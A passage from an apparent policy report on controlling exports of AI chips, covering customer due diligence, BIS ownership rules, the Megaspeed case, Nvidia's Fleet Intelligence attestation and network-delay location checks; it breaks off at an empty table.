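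Comparing the order with the buyer's business works well for obvious mismatches, such as BIS's standard example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. The check works badly for AI chips because the most natural buyer is a cloud company, and a front for smugglers would describe its business the same way an honest cloud company would. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check "low" because a capable evader can set up or buy a company whose business justifies the order.

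The site is harder to fake. The chips in this order, with the rest of their servers and cooling, would probably draw more than 10 megawatts, the size at which BIS recommends additional scrutiny of a data center. The seller can ask for the lease and the electricity contract, and call the landlord and the utility to confirm them. BIS also recommends visiting the site or sending an independent auditor. A smuggler can still rent a real hall with power for a few months, but that costs far more than setting up a website.

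A sale can still go ahead if the buyer can explain a red flag. Suppose the Malaysian company was founded in 2023. BIS wants sellers to look at companies formed after October 2022, when the chip controls began, but many legitimate AI cloud companies are that young. The seller might ask for audited accounts, proof of funding and contracts with customers. If these don't explain the red flag, BIS tells the seller to drop the sale or submit the facts in a license application. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, the seller would finally sign a standard form stating that it had screened the customer, verified the owners and resolved any red flags, and upload it to a BIS platform that does not exist yet.

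### What counts as knowing

The "knowledge" that makes an exporter liable can fall short of certainty. Under the definition quoted on NYU's compliance and enforcement blog, investigators can infer it from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or "willful avoidance of facts". One employee's knowledge can count as the company's, so a salesperson who hears that the servers will be sent on to Shenzhen can make the company liable.

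BIS calls deliberate ignorance "self-blinding". Its example is a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the real end use. BIS would usually treat such a policy as an aggravating factor.

The 2025 guidance gives chip sellers less reason to avoid looking into their buyers, because it treats missing information as a red flag. If a seller can't determine where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered, it has a red flag to resolve, whether the buyer refused to answer or the seller never asked.

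### Who owns the buyer

Historically, a listing covered only the company BIS named, so a legally separate subsidiary could keep buying. In September 2025, BIS published the Affiliates Rule (BIS, 2025), which would automatically extend the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50%, directly or indirectly. BIS suspended the rule that November after a trade agreement with China. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that BIS has extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, and that the rule will return after that unless BIS acts again.

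The calculation adds up the shares of all listed owners. Kharon, a company that sells ownership screening, gives an example in which listed Company A owns 35% of Company C and listed Company B owns 15%:

35% + 15% = 50%, so the rule covers Company C.

If C owns half of Company D, the rule covers D too. C counts as fully restricted when its stake in D is assessed, so it doesn't matter that A and B together indirectly own only 25% of D. If B sold one percentage point of its stake in C, both C and D would fall outside the rule. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) adds that the test is based on ownership, not control. A listed company that held 49% of another company's shares and every seat on its board would not trigger the rule, though a careful exporter would treat that as a red flag.

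While the suspension lasts, exporters can't treat every unlisted subsidiary as safe. According to Kharon, BIS considers it a likely violation to sell to a company that acts as a front for a listed one. Lawyers disagree about whether Red Flag 29 still applies, which requires an exporter who knows of a listed owner to determine that owner's percentage stake or get a license. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says it does. That seems wrong, because BIS's published text marks Red Flag 29 as stayed along with the rest, and the November extension amended the same part of the regulations.

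The license requirement for AI chips covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, even if the parent is on no list. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed this on May 31. The requirement dates from November 2023, and the AI Diffusion Rule moved it into a new worldwide license requirement in January 2025. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new rule's requirements, some exporters were unsure whether the older one still applied. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported a claim that Chinese-owned subsidiaries had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips through this gap. The guidance let legitimate data centers keep using the chips they already had. Since BIS has now rescinded the Diffusion Rule, exporters should work from the text of the November 2023 rule, not from the paragraph the guidance cites.

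The headquarters test and the 50% test can give different results. A Johor subsidiary of an unlisted Chinese internet company fails the headquarters test but passes the 50% test. A Singapore company half owned by listed firms from several countries might pass the headquarters test but fail the 50% test.

Tracing all this by hand is slow, so many exporters use automated platforms. Avellar and Grunewald name SolidIntel, AEB and WireScreen. Such software typically matches the buyer's name against the lists, allowing for spelling variants, then uses corporate filings to map who owns whom and flags any ownership path to a listed or Chinese parent.

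The map is missing any owners that the filings leave out. Some registries don't publish shareholders, some show only the first layer, and a nominee (someone who holds shares on another person's behalf) looks like a real owner. Suppose a platform finds that a listed company owns 35% of a buyer but can't identify who owns another 20%. The true listed share could be from 35% to 55%, so software that reports "35%, below threshold" misleads its user. The software should show both the known and unknown shares, and send the case to a person whenever they add up to 50% or more. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS may eventually have to accredit platforms and set minimum standards for their data.

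### Auditing the seller's files

The seller does the KYC check and also profits from the sale, so someone independent should review its work. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, the seller must hold an approved KYC report for every customer who buys more than a set number of chips in twelve months. BIS's platform would start from licenses, export filings, invoices and serial numbers, then look for the matching reports, because an audit that started from the seller's own customer list would miss anyone the seller had left off.

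With a hypothetical threshold of 500 chips, the result might look like this:

| Buyer in the shipment records | Chips in 12 months | KYC report |
|---|---|---|
| Company A, Johor | 10,000 | Complete |
| Company B, Penang | 1,200 | Covers a different site |
| Company C, Singapore | 900 | None |
| Company D, Bangkok | 450 | None |
| Company E, Bangkok | 400 | None |

The software would flag B and C immediately. D and E are each below the threshold, but if one person owns both, that person has bought 850 chips without any check. To notice this, the auditor has to group buyers by details other than their names, such as delivery address, bank account or directors. The auditor also needs the seller's invoices and payment records to catch servers that never passed through the United States.

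A completeness check catches missing reports much better than false ones, because a forged ownership chart passes it. Under the proposal, BIS officers would review the high-risk reports, but an auditor should also repeat a sample of the original checks by ordering the registry extract directly and calling the data center. BIS would have to accredit auditors and set the threshold before such audits could start.

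### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, was a large Nvidia customer, and US authorities have investigated since 2024 whether it diverted chips to China. Its executive Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang, took a controlling stake in 2023 and left in August 2025, according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*. STVR's *Šéf Nvidie vypovedal pred americkým senátom takmer tri hodiny* (2026) reports that at the December 3 Senate hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said Megaspeed's purchases totaled more than $4.5 billion, and Senator John Kennedy said Nvidia's margin on the chips was 75%. If both figures are right, Nvidia earned about $3.4 billion from a customer it was responsible for checking.

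The Commerce Department opened its inquiry after noticing suspicious activity, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) summarizes the later steps from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list.

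Jensen Huang explained that decision to senators by saying that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had acted after Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments, according to The Korea Times. Given the timing, the government's request for records a month earlier may also have contributed. The Korea Times also says that Teter's own testimony, given the day before Huang's, contradicted it, so Huang's account may not be definitive.

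The blocked inspections matter more than any successful ones. Inspectors can use a sample of boxes to judge the rest only if they choose the sample themselves. If a buyer can refuse to open ten boxes in a hundred, those ten could be the empty ones, even if the other ninety look fine. The refusal was a breach if Megaspeed's contracts gave Nvidia a right to inspect. Otherwise, Nvidia could do little except stop selling to Megaspeed. It did stop, but most or all of the chips it sold Megaspeed had already shipped.

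Several of the most serious claims remain in dispute:

| Claim | Who makes it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | Warren told Huang that smugglers had taken his chips there; the Justice Department is investigating | Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls; Huang says Nvidia has found no proof but is still investigating |
| Its main data center customers were Chinese firms with links to China's defense ministry | Kennedy | Megaspeed says its business is legitimate and lawful |
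| Nvidia must have known | Warren | Huang denies it and says his statements were truthful |
| Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | US officials suspect it | China calls the accusation groundless; Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was a spy |

Kennedy's claim about customers is separate from the claim about smuggling. Renting chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies was mostly legal until November 2026, so Megaspeed could have had many Chinese customers without moving any chips to China.

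Huang told the committee that, to his knowledge, Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them or would do so, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*. The legal standard also covers a seller who disregards a high probability of diversion, so it matters when he learned of the concerns about Megaspeed. He testified that he learned of government investigations into the company "sometime in 2024" but could not recall when he learned of Nvidia's decision to stop selling to it, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Engadget also reports that he told Bloomberg in November 2025 that Nvidia had found "no diversion", five months after it stopped selling to Megaspeed.

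A compliance team can't account for a conflict of interest it hasn't been told about. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, saying he would demand that Nvidia preserve all related records. Those should include its KYC file on Megaspeed, which is the best evidence of what Nvidia asked before it shipped.

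BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, citing a risk of diversion. The listing does not establish that diversion happened. Until then, anyone who screened Megaspeed against the list would have found no match, though the government had been investigating for almost two years, if not longer. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the listing, but its no-sell list was internal, so a reseller that relied on government lists would have had no warning. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained about the delay and questioned whether Nvidia had known its client.

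BIS listed six linked companies at the same time. Two have Megaspeed in their names, but a search for "Megaspeed" would have missed the other four, which are Swiftdata, Apex Enterprise Solutions, Speedmatrix and MSFusion. This is the practical reason to trace owners. Because the Affiliates Rule is suspended, BIS had to name each company separately, and the listing would not automatically cover a new affiliate.

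The effect of the listing is disputed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House export control official, argued that it would barely affect Megaspeed's supply of Nvidia chips, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan and BIS had left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips made abroad, and that the listing adds a presumption that BIS will refuse a license. The article appears to be right about advanced chips.

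### What the file is worth after delivery

A good KYC file shows who the buyer was on the day of the sale, who owned it on paper, whether it had somewhere to put the chips and what it promised to do with them. The whole file could still be accurate if the Malaysian company ships its servers to Shenzhen a week after delivery. Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat KYC as a screen before export, not as a way to monitor chips afterward.

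Later, the file still gives an inspector an address and an expected chip count, and it gives a prosecutor a signed promise. A buyer that certified it would install 10,000 chips in Johor can't easily claim that it always meant to resell them.

Alice Huang took control of Megaspeed during 2023, so a check on the company from early that year could have been out of date by the end of it. Sellers can help keep their checks current by requiring customers to report changes of ownership and by screening existing customers again whenever BIS updates its lists. They have the most leverage when a customer wants something from them, such as a repair. BIS already treats a request to service or upgrade equipment as a red flag if the seller has reason to doubt that anyone obtained the required license, so a repair request can be a reason to recheck a customer years after the first check.

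## Hardware attestation: proving which chip is answering

To check whether the 10,000 chips that a buyer promised to install in Johor are still in its racks, a verifier has to identify the chips themselves, because customer files and printed labels aren't enough. With attestation, each chip uses a key stored inside it to sign a statement that identifies the chip and its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it. A computer can request this statement from all 10,000 chips every day, so the verifier doesn't have to rely on a sample.

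### How a signature identifies a chip

The chip signs with a secret key, called the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, as with a server maker's signed parts list.

A toy version with small numbers shows how this works. The chip's private key is 7, and its public key consists of the numbers 3 and 33. To sign the message 4, the chip raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

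4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16, so the signature is 16.

The verifier raises the signature to the power of 3, divides by 33 and again keeps the remainder:

16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4, which gives back the message, 4.

An outsider could find the 7 here by trying a few numbers, so real keys are far longer, and many systems use other formulas. Real systems also sign a hash of the message, which is a short fingerprint calculated from it, instead of the message itself. Changing one character of the message changes the hash, and finding another message with the same hash is impractical.

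A valid signature shows only that the signer had the private key. The verifier has to check several other things before concluding that the signer was a genuine Nvidia chip.

### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chip in the Johor data center is one the seller shipped there. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes an attestation system in which a program on the server collects evidence from the chip, one Nvidia service supplies official reference values, and another compares the two.

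| Step | What happens | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | The verifier sends a new random number, called a nonce, and the chip includes it in its report | Reusing a report that the chip signed last month |
| Measurement | The report includes hashes of the firmware and settings the chip is running | Taking a version number on trust |
| Signature | The chip signs the report, nonce included, with its private key | Altering the report on its way to the verifier |
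| Certificate chain | The verifier traces the chip's public key back to Nvidia | A key that someone made up, for instance in software that imitates a chip |
| Reference values | The verifier compares the hashes with those Nvidia has published for that version | Firmware that Nvidia did not release |
| Revocation | The verifier asks whether Nvidia has withdrawn any certificate in the chain | A key that Nvidia already knows someone has compromised |

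A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular chip or organization. The chip's certificate is signed by the holder of a higher certificate, and so on up to Nvidia's root certificate, which the verifier already has and trusts. Without this chain, anyone could generate a key pair on a laptop and sign reports that pass the signature check.

The random number has to come from the verifier. If the owner could choose it, he could have the chip sign a year's worth of reports in advance and then sell the chip.

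According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists every item in an attestation result, the verifier also checks the signatures and certificates on the reference values. Otherwise an evader could alter the firmware and supply false reference values to match. Each reply from the revocation service includes its own random number, so nobody can reuse an old "good" reply after Nvidia has revoked the certificate. Revocation affects only attestation, so a chip with a revoked certificate can still run AI models as fast as before.

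The attestation result gives an overall pass or fail and the details behind it, including the hardware model, a chip identifier, the firmware and driver versions, and whether debugging is turned on. It does not include the chip's location or owner.

A failed check is weak evidence of cheating, because a check can also fail when a certificate has expired or the verifier could not fetch the reference values. An auditor should therefore read the details of the failure before accusing anyone.

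To use hardware attestation for export control, the auditor needs a table that links each chip's cryptographic identity to the serial number on the seller's invoice. Nvidia is in the best position to make this table because it handles both at the start of the chip's life. In a chip registry, the cryptographic identity would be one more field in the manufacturing entry.

The auditor can use that table to settle the earlier case of one serial number listed in two places. She challenges the chip in each position. If the identities in the answers differ, a technician probably mistyped a number, and one of the identities may belong to a chip that seemed to be missing. If the identities match, one position has no working chip of its own, and something there is relaying the challenge to the other. If one position doesn't answer, someone should open that server.

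The same check would have made the scheme alleged in the Super Micro indictment harder to carry out, because a dummy server has no chip with the right private key. The inspectors would have had to turn the servers on and challenge them, which takes longer than reading labels.

### Fleet Intelligence, a working system

Nvidia has built attestation into Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring large numbers of its chips. In its post announcing the general release, Nvidia promoted the service mainly as a way to find overheating, faults and idle machines. It didn't mention export control, but the service already had the parts a verifier needs.

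A data center operator installs a small program, called the agent, on each server and enrolls the server with the service using a token from Nvidia's website. The agent is open source, so anyone can read its code, and it only reads data from the machine, without changing any settings. According to Nvidia's *Inventory* page, a new server appears on the operator's dashboard within about one to five minutes of enrolling.

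From then on, the agent sends readings to Nvidia every minute and runs an attestation every 24 hours. These are the defaults on Nvidia's *Configuration* page, and the operator can shorten the attestation interval to as little as five minutes. For each attestation, the agent collects signed measurements from the chips and sends them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. The service compares them with the reference values and returns a pass or fail, which the operator sees on the dashboard. The random number probably comes from Nvidia rather than the operator, because Nvidia's *Usage* page lists the address of a nonce service among what the agent receives at enrollment.

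A daily check is frequent enough for export control. If the chips in the reported DeepSeek case had been attesting daily, their attestations would all have stopped within a day of the dismantling, probably long before the chips crossed a border. An inspector visiting twice a year could have missed the dismantling for months.

But the operator controls the agent and can turn attestation off, remove the server from the service, or have the agent write its data to a local file instead of sending it to Nvidia. These options make sense in a monitoring tool that customers choose to install, but if the tool is required for compliance, someone has to detect when customers use them.

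Three parties see different things:

| Party | What it can see |
|---|---|
| Operator | Every enrolled server and its chips, software versions, power use, temperature, utilization, faults and attestation results |
| Nvidia | Whatever the agent sends, since Nvidia hosts the service, plus the evidence for each attestation |
| BIS | What the operator or Nvidia gives it, for example in an audit |

In November, Nvidia described Fleet Intelligence as a tool customers can use to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia hasn't announced a direct feed to the government. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the November announcement leaves open whether BIS will get any data outside those audits.

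An operator can download an inventory report as a CSV file and edit it before giving it to an auditor. The auditor should therefore ask for the signed results from Nvidia's attestation service, or get the report directly from Nvidia. This needs no new hardware and very little new software.

The auditor should also request the records before they are deleted. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives a default retention period of 365 days, which the operator can change. US export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years. A chip that disappeared 18 months before an audit might leave no trace in the service unless someone had extended the retention period or saved the reports.

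### Where the displayed location comes from

Fleet Intelligence groups servers into "compute zones". Nvidia's announcement of the software described these as sets of machines enrolled in the same physical or cloud location, so users could naturally read the zone on the dashboard as a measured position.

The zone shown on the dashboard is a label that the operator enters. In the earlier version of the service, an employee assigned servers to zones by hand on the dashboard. Since version 1.4.2, the agent has sent the zone name to the service, but the operator still has to supply it. If the operator leaves it out, the dashboard shows "Unassigned". If an operator entered "Johor" for a server in Shenzhen, the dashboard would show that server in Johor.

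Nvidia may also be measuring location separately. According to TRT World, an Nvidia official said in December 2025 that the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with servers run by Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also describes Fleet Intelligence as estimating location from delay.

Nvidia's public documentation doesn't describe such a measurement. The agent exports performance metrics, events, machine information and health check results. Nvidia could still time the agent's replies on its own servers, which the agent's manual wouldn't need to cover. The November announcement promises that customers can verify location but doesn't explain how, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia hasn't specified the method for audits either.

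Until Nvidia explains its method, BIS should treat the compute zone as the operator's own claim. If Nvidia does measure delays, BIS also needs to know which reply Nvidia is timing. A quick reply from the agent would show only that the server running the agent is nearby. A timed reply can show that the chip is nearby only if it depends on the chip's private key.

The internet address that a server connects from also gives weak evidence of its location, because many data centers send their traffic through an intermediate server called a proxy, which the agent supports. Nvidia would then see the address of the proxy, which could be in another city or country.

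### From optional tool to requirement

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves. Responding to Chinese accusations, it added that its chips contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Cloud companies including Lambda and IREN tested early versions. The service became generally available in May 2026.

On November 30, 2026, three days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs, and that it would keep checking in person that chips it had shipped were still at customers' sites.

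A hundred thousand chips is ten times the order in the Malaysian example, but a small part of what Nvidia has sold. There is no good public count of the data center chips in service. If Nvidia has at least 20 million processors in service, as its spokesperson's October remark suggests, the tool covers no more than 0.5% of them. Its share of data center AI chips could be higher, because the 20 million may include other kinds of processors. Nvidia said in May that it had learned from running hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service, so the number of chips covered in the field in November was probably smaller than the number Nvidia operates itself. The number covered was also well below Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, though that estimate isn't a count of physical chips.

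"Covered" may also mean only that a chip is monitored. Fleet Intelligence can monitor some chips it can't attest, and Nvidia didn't say how many of the 100,000 send signed evidence.

The requirement should raise the number, but Nvidia gave no start date or list of chip models. It also hasn't disclosed penalties for noncompliance, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The obvious penalty is to refuse new orders, but as with resale contracts, that deters only customers who want more chips.

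Nvidia picked a reasonable group to start with, since the requirement would reach customers like Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. A Malaysian shell company that claims to be an ordinary business or a reseller might fall outside it, depending on how Nvidia defines a neocloud, and so might the overseas sites of American cloud companies. Buyers who never meant to install their chips won't install an agent either, and their chips are the most likely to disappear.

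At least one seller is open to a broader requirement. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia. He called the new US export rules "another hurdle" for honest customers, but said his company would implement Fleet Intelligence if that helped those customers get approval for chips. BIS could make daily attestation a condition of licenses. That would also cover buyers who aren't neoclouds, and it would let the government itself penalize customers who turned the agent off.

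### Which chips can attest

Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips belong to its Hopper generation, and the B200 and B300 belong to the newer Blackwell generation. Vera Rubin is the generation after Blackwell. Fleet Intelligence monitors all three generations, but Nvidia documents attestation in the service only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

This is a serious gap, because Hopper chips make up much of the known smuggling. The Hao Global case involved H100s and H200s. Now that BIS may license H200s for China, a verifier also needs to tell licensed ones from smuggled ones. Fleet Intelligence can list a Hopper chip's serial number and temperature, but it can't back them up with a signature from the chip.

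Hopper chips have signing keys and can attest as part of confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from the company that runs the data center. The chip proves its identity and which firmware it is running before the customer trusts it with any data. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the single-chip process as identical on Hopper and Blackwell, with the same software and checks.

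Nvidia's documentation limits its attestation software to confidential virtual machines, which are sealed-off environments protected by the host's processor. Fleet Intelligence attests chips outside that mode, but only Blackwell and newer ones, according to Nvidia's *DEB Installation* page. Neither system therefore covers a Hopper server that isn't running a confidential virtual machine.

Nvidia could close the gap by extending its ordinary attestation to Hopper. TRT World reported in December 2025 that the company was exploring support for Hopper and for Ampere, the generation before it. A year later, Nvidia's documentation still excludes Hopper. It isn't clear whether the obstacle is in the hardware or only in the software. BIS should ask Nvidia, because a software update could be ready within a year, but a hardware change would not help chips already in service.

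In the meantime, an auditor could ask an operator to restart a small sample of Hopper servers in confidential-computing mode, attest them once and return them to normal work. This works only if the server's main processor also supports the mode. Restarting the servers would interrupt customers' jobs, so the method suits occasional audits rather than daily checks.

Other chip designers have some of the technology needed for attestation. AMD's server processors can sign attestation reports, but these reports identify the processor, not an AI chip installed next to it. Google puts a security chip called Titan in its servers to check their firmware and give each machine an identity. It has historically kept most of its AI chips, called TPUs, in its own data centers, so it has had less need to prove to outsiders where they are. Neither company appears to offer customers a service like Fleet Intelligence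 for export audits. A requirement written around Nvidia's product would leave out AMD's chips, though the same export thresholds apply to them. BIS could instead specify what any attestation must contain and let each company build its own.

### The computer between the chip and the verifier

An AI chip normally has no direct connection to Nvidia's service. According to Nvidia's *Architecture* page, data passes from the GPU through the driver and two layers of monitoring software to the agent, which sends it over the internet. All of this software runs on the server that contains the GPU (the host), which the operator controls.

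If the host changes the chip's identity or firmware measurements, the signature no longer matches. But Nvidia describes no such signature on the compute zone or on the power and utilization readings, so an operator can alter those before they leave the host. Because the agent is open source, a dishonest operator could also run a modified copy, so publishing the code helps honest customers more than it helps the verifier.

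The host can also relay messages, so a valid signature doesn't prove where the chip is. Suppose Nvidia's service sends a challenge to a server in Johor. The server could forward it to a machine in Shenzhen, where the missing chip signs it, and then return the answer. All six steps would succeed, because the right chip signed a fresh challenge with the right firmware, but the verifier would learn only that the chip exists and works somewhere.

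An inspector in the building can fairly easily rule out an answer relayed from a chip elsewhere. She disconnects the server from every network, connects her own laptop to it and sends the challenge herself. If a valid answer comes back, the chip has to be in the room. Nvidia's software includes a local verifier that can check the evidence without the company's remote service, though she would need to bring the reference values and check for revoked certificates later. She should also start the server from her own trusted disk and look for hidden wireless equipment.

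Confidential computing can make a verifier more confident, without a visit, that the expected software is handling the chip's answers. The host's processor signs a statement about the software in the protected virtual machine, and the GPU signs one about itself. Intel calls this composite attestation in the documentation for Trust Authority, its service that checks the processor's statement and forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia. But the signatures don't establish the server's location, and both would be just as valid if it were in Shenzhen.

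### Owners, and chips that don't answer

A chip keeps the same key when it is sold, so attestation doesn't reveal a change of owner. The account that enrolled the server is only a rough guide to ownership, because Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence to owners, operators and cloud tenants. If a tenant enrolls a rented server, the account identifies the tenant. Identifying the owner still requires the registry and the customer file.

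The dashboard doesn't reveal missing chips, because it lists only the servers that someone has enrolled, not all the servers that Nvidia's customers have bought. If the operator in the earlier example enrolled all 9,951 chips in its racks, the dashboard would show every one passing, with no sign of the 49 missing from the order. To find those, the verifier has to start from the sales list and look for chips that have never completed an attestation.

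Even a chip that has answered before can stop answering for innocent reasons. It may have failed, the operator may have turned the server off for maintenance, or a new firewall setting may be blocking the agent. The attestation service can also go down, which affects every chip that attests through it. Intel warns that its service will not issue a result for a GPU if Nvidia's is unavailable.

Suppose 0.5% of the 10,000 chips in a data center fail to answer on an ordinary day for reasons like these. That is 50 chips, about as many as the 49 missing ones, so the verifier could learn very little from one day's count of unanswered challenges. A record over several weeks is much more useful, because maintenance affects different servers on different days, while a chip that has been removed never answers again.

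The easiest way to defeat attestation is to unplug the chip, so BIS or Nvidia could require owners to explain any chip that has not answered for a set period, such as 14 days. The auditor would then check some of the explanations or ask to see the chip. If an owner gives no explanation, that should count against the owner in the next license application.

Nvidia has not announced a rule of this kind. Such a rule would need no new technology, but it would need staff to follow up on missing answers. At the same 0.5% rate, the 100,000 chips that Fleet Intelligence now covers would leave 500 challenges unanswered a day. Software can filter out those that resolve themselves, so staff would only need to look into the persistent ones.

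### What happens if a key leaks

Hardware attestation depends on the private key staying inside the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could build software that answered every challenge in the chip's place, while the chip did other work anywhere in the world. Security researchers have broken the protections of trusted hardware from several manufacturers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) predicts that evaders will probably be able to get around on-chip verification until there is substantial further research.

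Baker and colleagues want to verify what a rival state's chips are computing, even when that state is determined to hide it. Export control is an easier task, because identifying a chip is simpler than verifying what it computes, and most smugglers have far fewer resources than a state.

The damage from a leaked key depends on which key it is. If every chip has its own key, an evader who extracts one can impersonate only that chip, and would have to repeat the work for each of the others. A leaked key higher up in the certificate chain would be much worse, because its holder could certify any number of imaginary chips. Nvidia can revoke compromised certificates, but only after it finds out about them. One warning sign would be the same chip identity appearing in two places at once, which Nvidia could look for in the data it already collects.

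Nvidia issues the certificates, publishes the reference values, runs the main verification service and decides what to revoke, while profiting from the sales that the system is meant to check. BIS or an accredited auditor could reduce the dependence on Nvidia by checking the signatures on its own computers. Either would still have to trust Nvidia's root certificate and its list of which chip went to which customer.

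Extracting hundreds of keys would be far too much work for a broker smuggling a few hundred chips. It would be easier to buy Hopper chips, which Fleet Intelligence can't attest, or to buy through a company that Nvidia doesn't count as a neocloud. Closing those two gaps would probably reduce smuggling more in the next year than making the keys harder to steal.

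## Network delay: estimating where a chip is

A signed answer proves that a particular chip exists and works, but a server in Johor could have fetched that answer from a chip in Shenzhen. Delay-based location verification relies on the fact that fetching it takes time, because no signal travels faster than light. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a challenge, times the answer and calculates the chip's maximum possible distance.

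### From milliseconds to kilometers

Light covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond (ms) in a vacuum and about two thirds of that in glass, so a signal in a fiber-optic cable travels about 200 km per millisecond. During a round trip the signal covers the distance *d* twice. If the round-trip time is *t* milliseconds, then:

2*d* ≤ 200 × *t*, so *d* ≤ 100 × *t*

Suppose a buyer has declared that a chip is in Johor, and a landmark in nearby Singapore sends the chip a challenge and receives its signed answer 3 ms later. The chip is then within 300 km of the landmark. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km away, and a signal through fiber would need at least 20 ms to get there and back, so the chip is not in China. The landmark times the exchange with its own clock, so an owner gains nothing by tampering with the chip's clock. Each challenge is new, as in ordinary attestation.

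A slow response proves very little about a chip's location. If a chip takes 40 ms to respond, it could be 4,000 km away or across the street on a congested network. Internet traffic also takes indirect routes. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives an average round-trip time of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

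An owner can also slow the answer down on purpose, which causes errors in any system that estimates distance from delay. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which added delay moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. A verifier can avoid this problem by checking only whether the chip answered within a fixed time limit, because added delay can only make the chip fail. If an owner slows the answers so much that the chip could be anywhere on Earth, AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) suggests treating the delay itself as a warning sign.

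A sensible limit for Johor would be 13 ms, because a signal traveling at the speed of light needs just over 13 ms to reach Hainan and return. The limit is based on the speed of light, at which a millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to 150 km, because radio and laser links are faster than fiber and come close to that speed. A chip that is really in Johor and answers in 3 ms would be 10 ms under the limit.

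### Time spent inside the chip

For the 3 ms in this example, we assume that the chip signs instantly. Nvidia doesn't appear to publish how long its chips take to sign a challenge, so the signing times below are assumptions.

| Signing time | Total round-trip time | Farthest the chip could be | Does this rule out Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 3 ms | 300 km | Yes |
| 10 ms | 13 ms | 1,300 km | Yes |
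| 200 ms | 203 ms | 20,300 km | No |

No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart, so an answer that takes 203 ms could have come from anywhere. The test can no longer rule out Hainan once the total response time reaches 20 ms, which leaves 17 ms for signing.

The landmark can safely subtract only the shortest time in which any chip of that model could sign. If every chip took exactly 200 ms, the landmark could subtract the full signing time. But if signing takes between 185 and 205 ms, an honest chip in Johor that needs 205 ms answers after 208 ms, and subtracting 185 ms leaves 23 ms, or 2,300 km. The test fails again, so a consistent signing time matters more than a short one.

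A better solution is to do the slow step, signing, before the timing starts. The chip signs a message that sets up a shared secret with the landmark. The timed challenge then needs only a keyed hash, which takes microseconds to compute and can't be computed without the secret. Cryptographers have designed protocols for this kind of timing, called distance-bounding protocols, since 1993.

The secret has to stay inside the AI chip, or the landmark measures only the server's response time. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an undated implementation outline, builds on the IAPS study of the same title. In its design, the main processor handles the connection but can pass on only messages that the AI chip has signed.

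### Where the margin is thin

How well the test works depends mostly on how far the declared site is from China. The table uses rough map distances and assumes a landmark in or near the same city.

| Declared site | Nearest part of China | Round trip through fiber | Round trip at the full speed of light |
|---|---|---|---|
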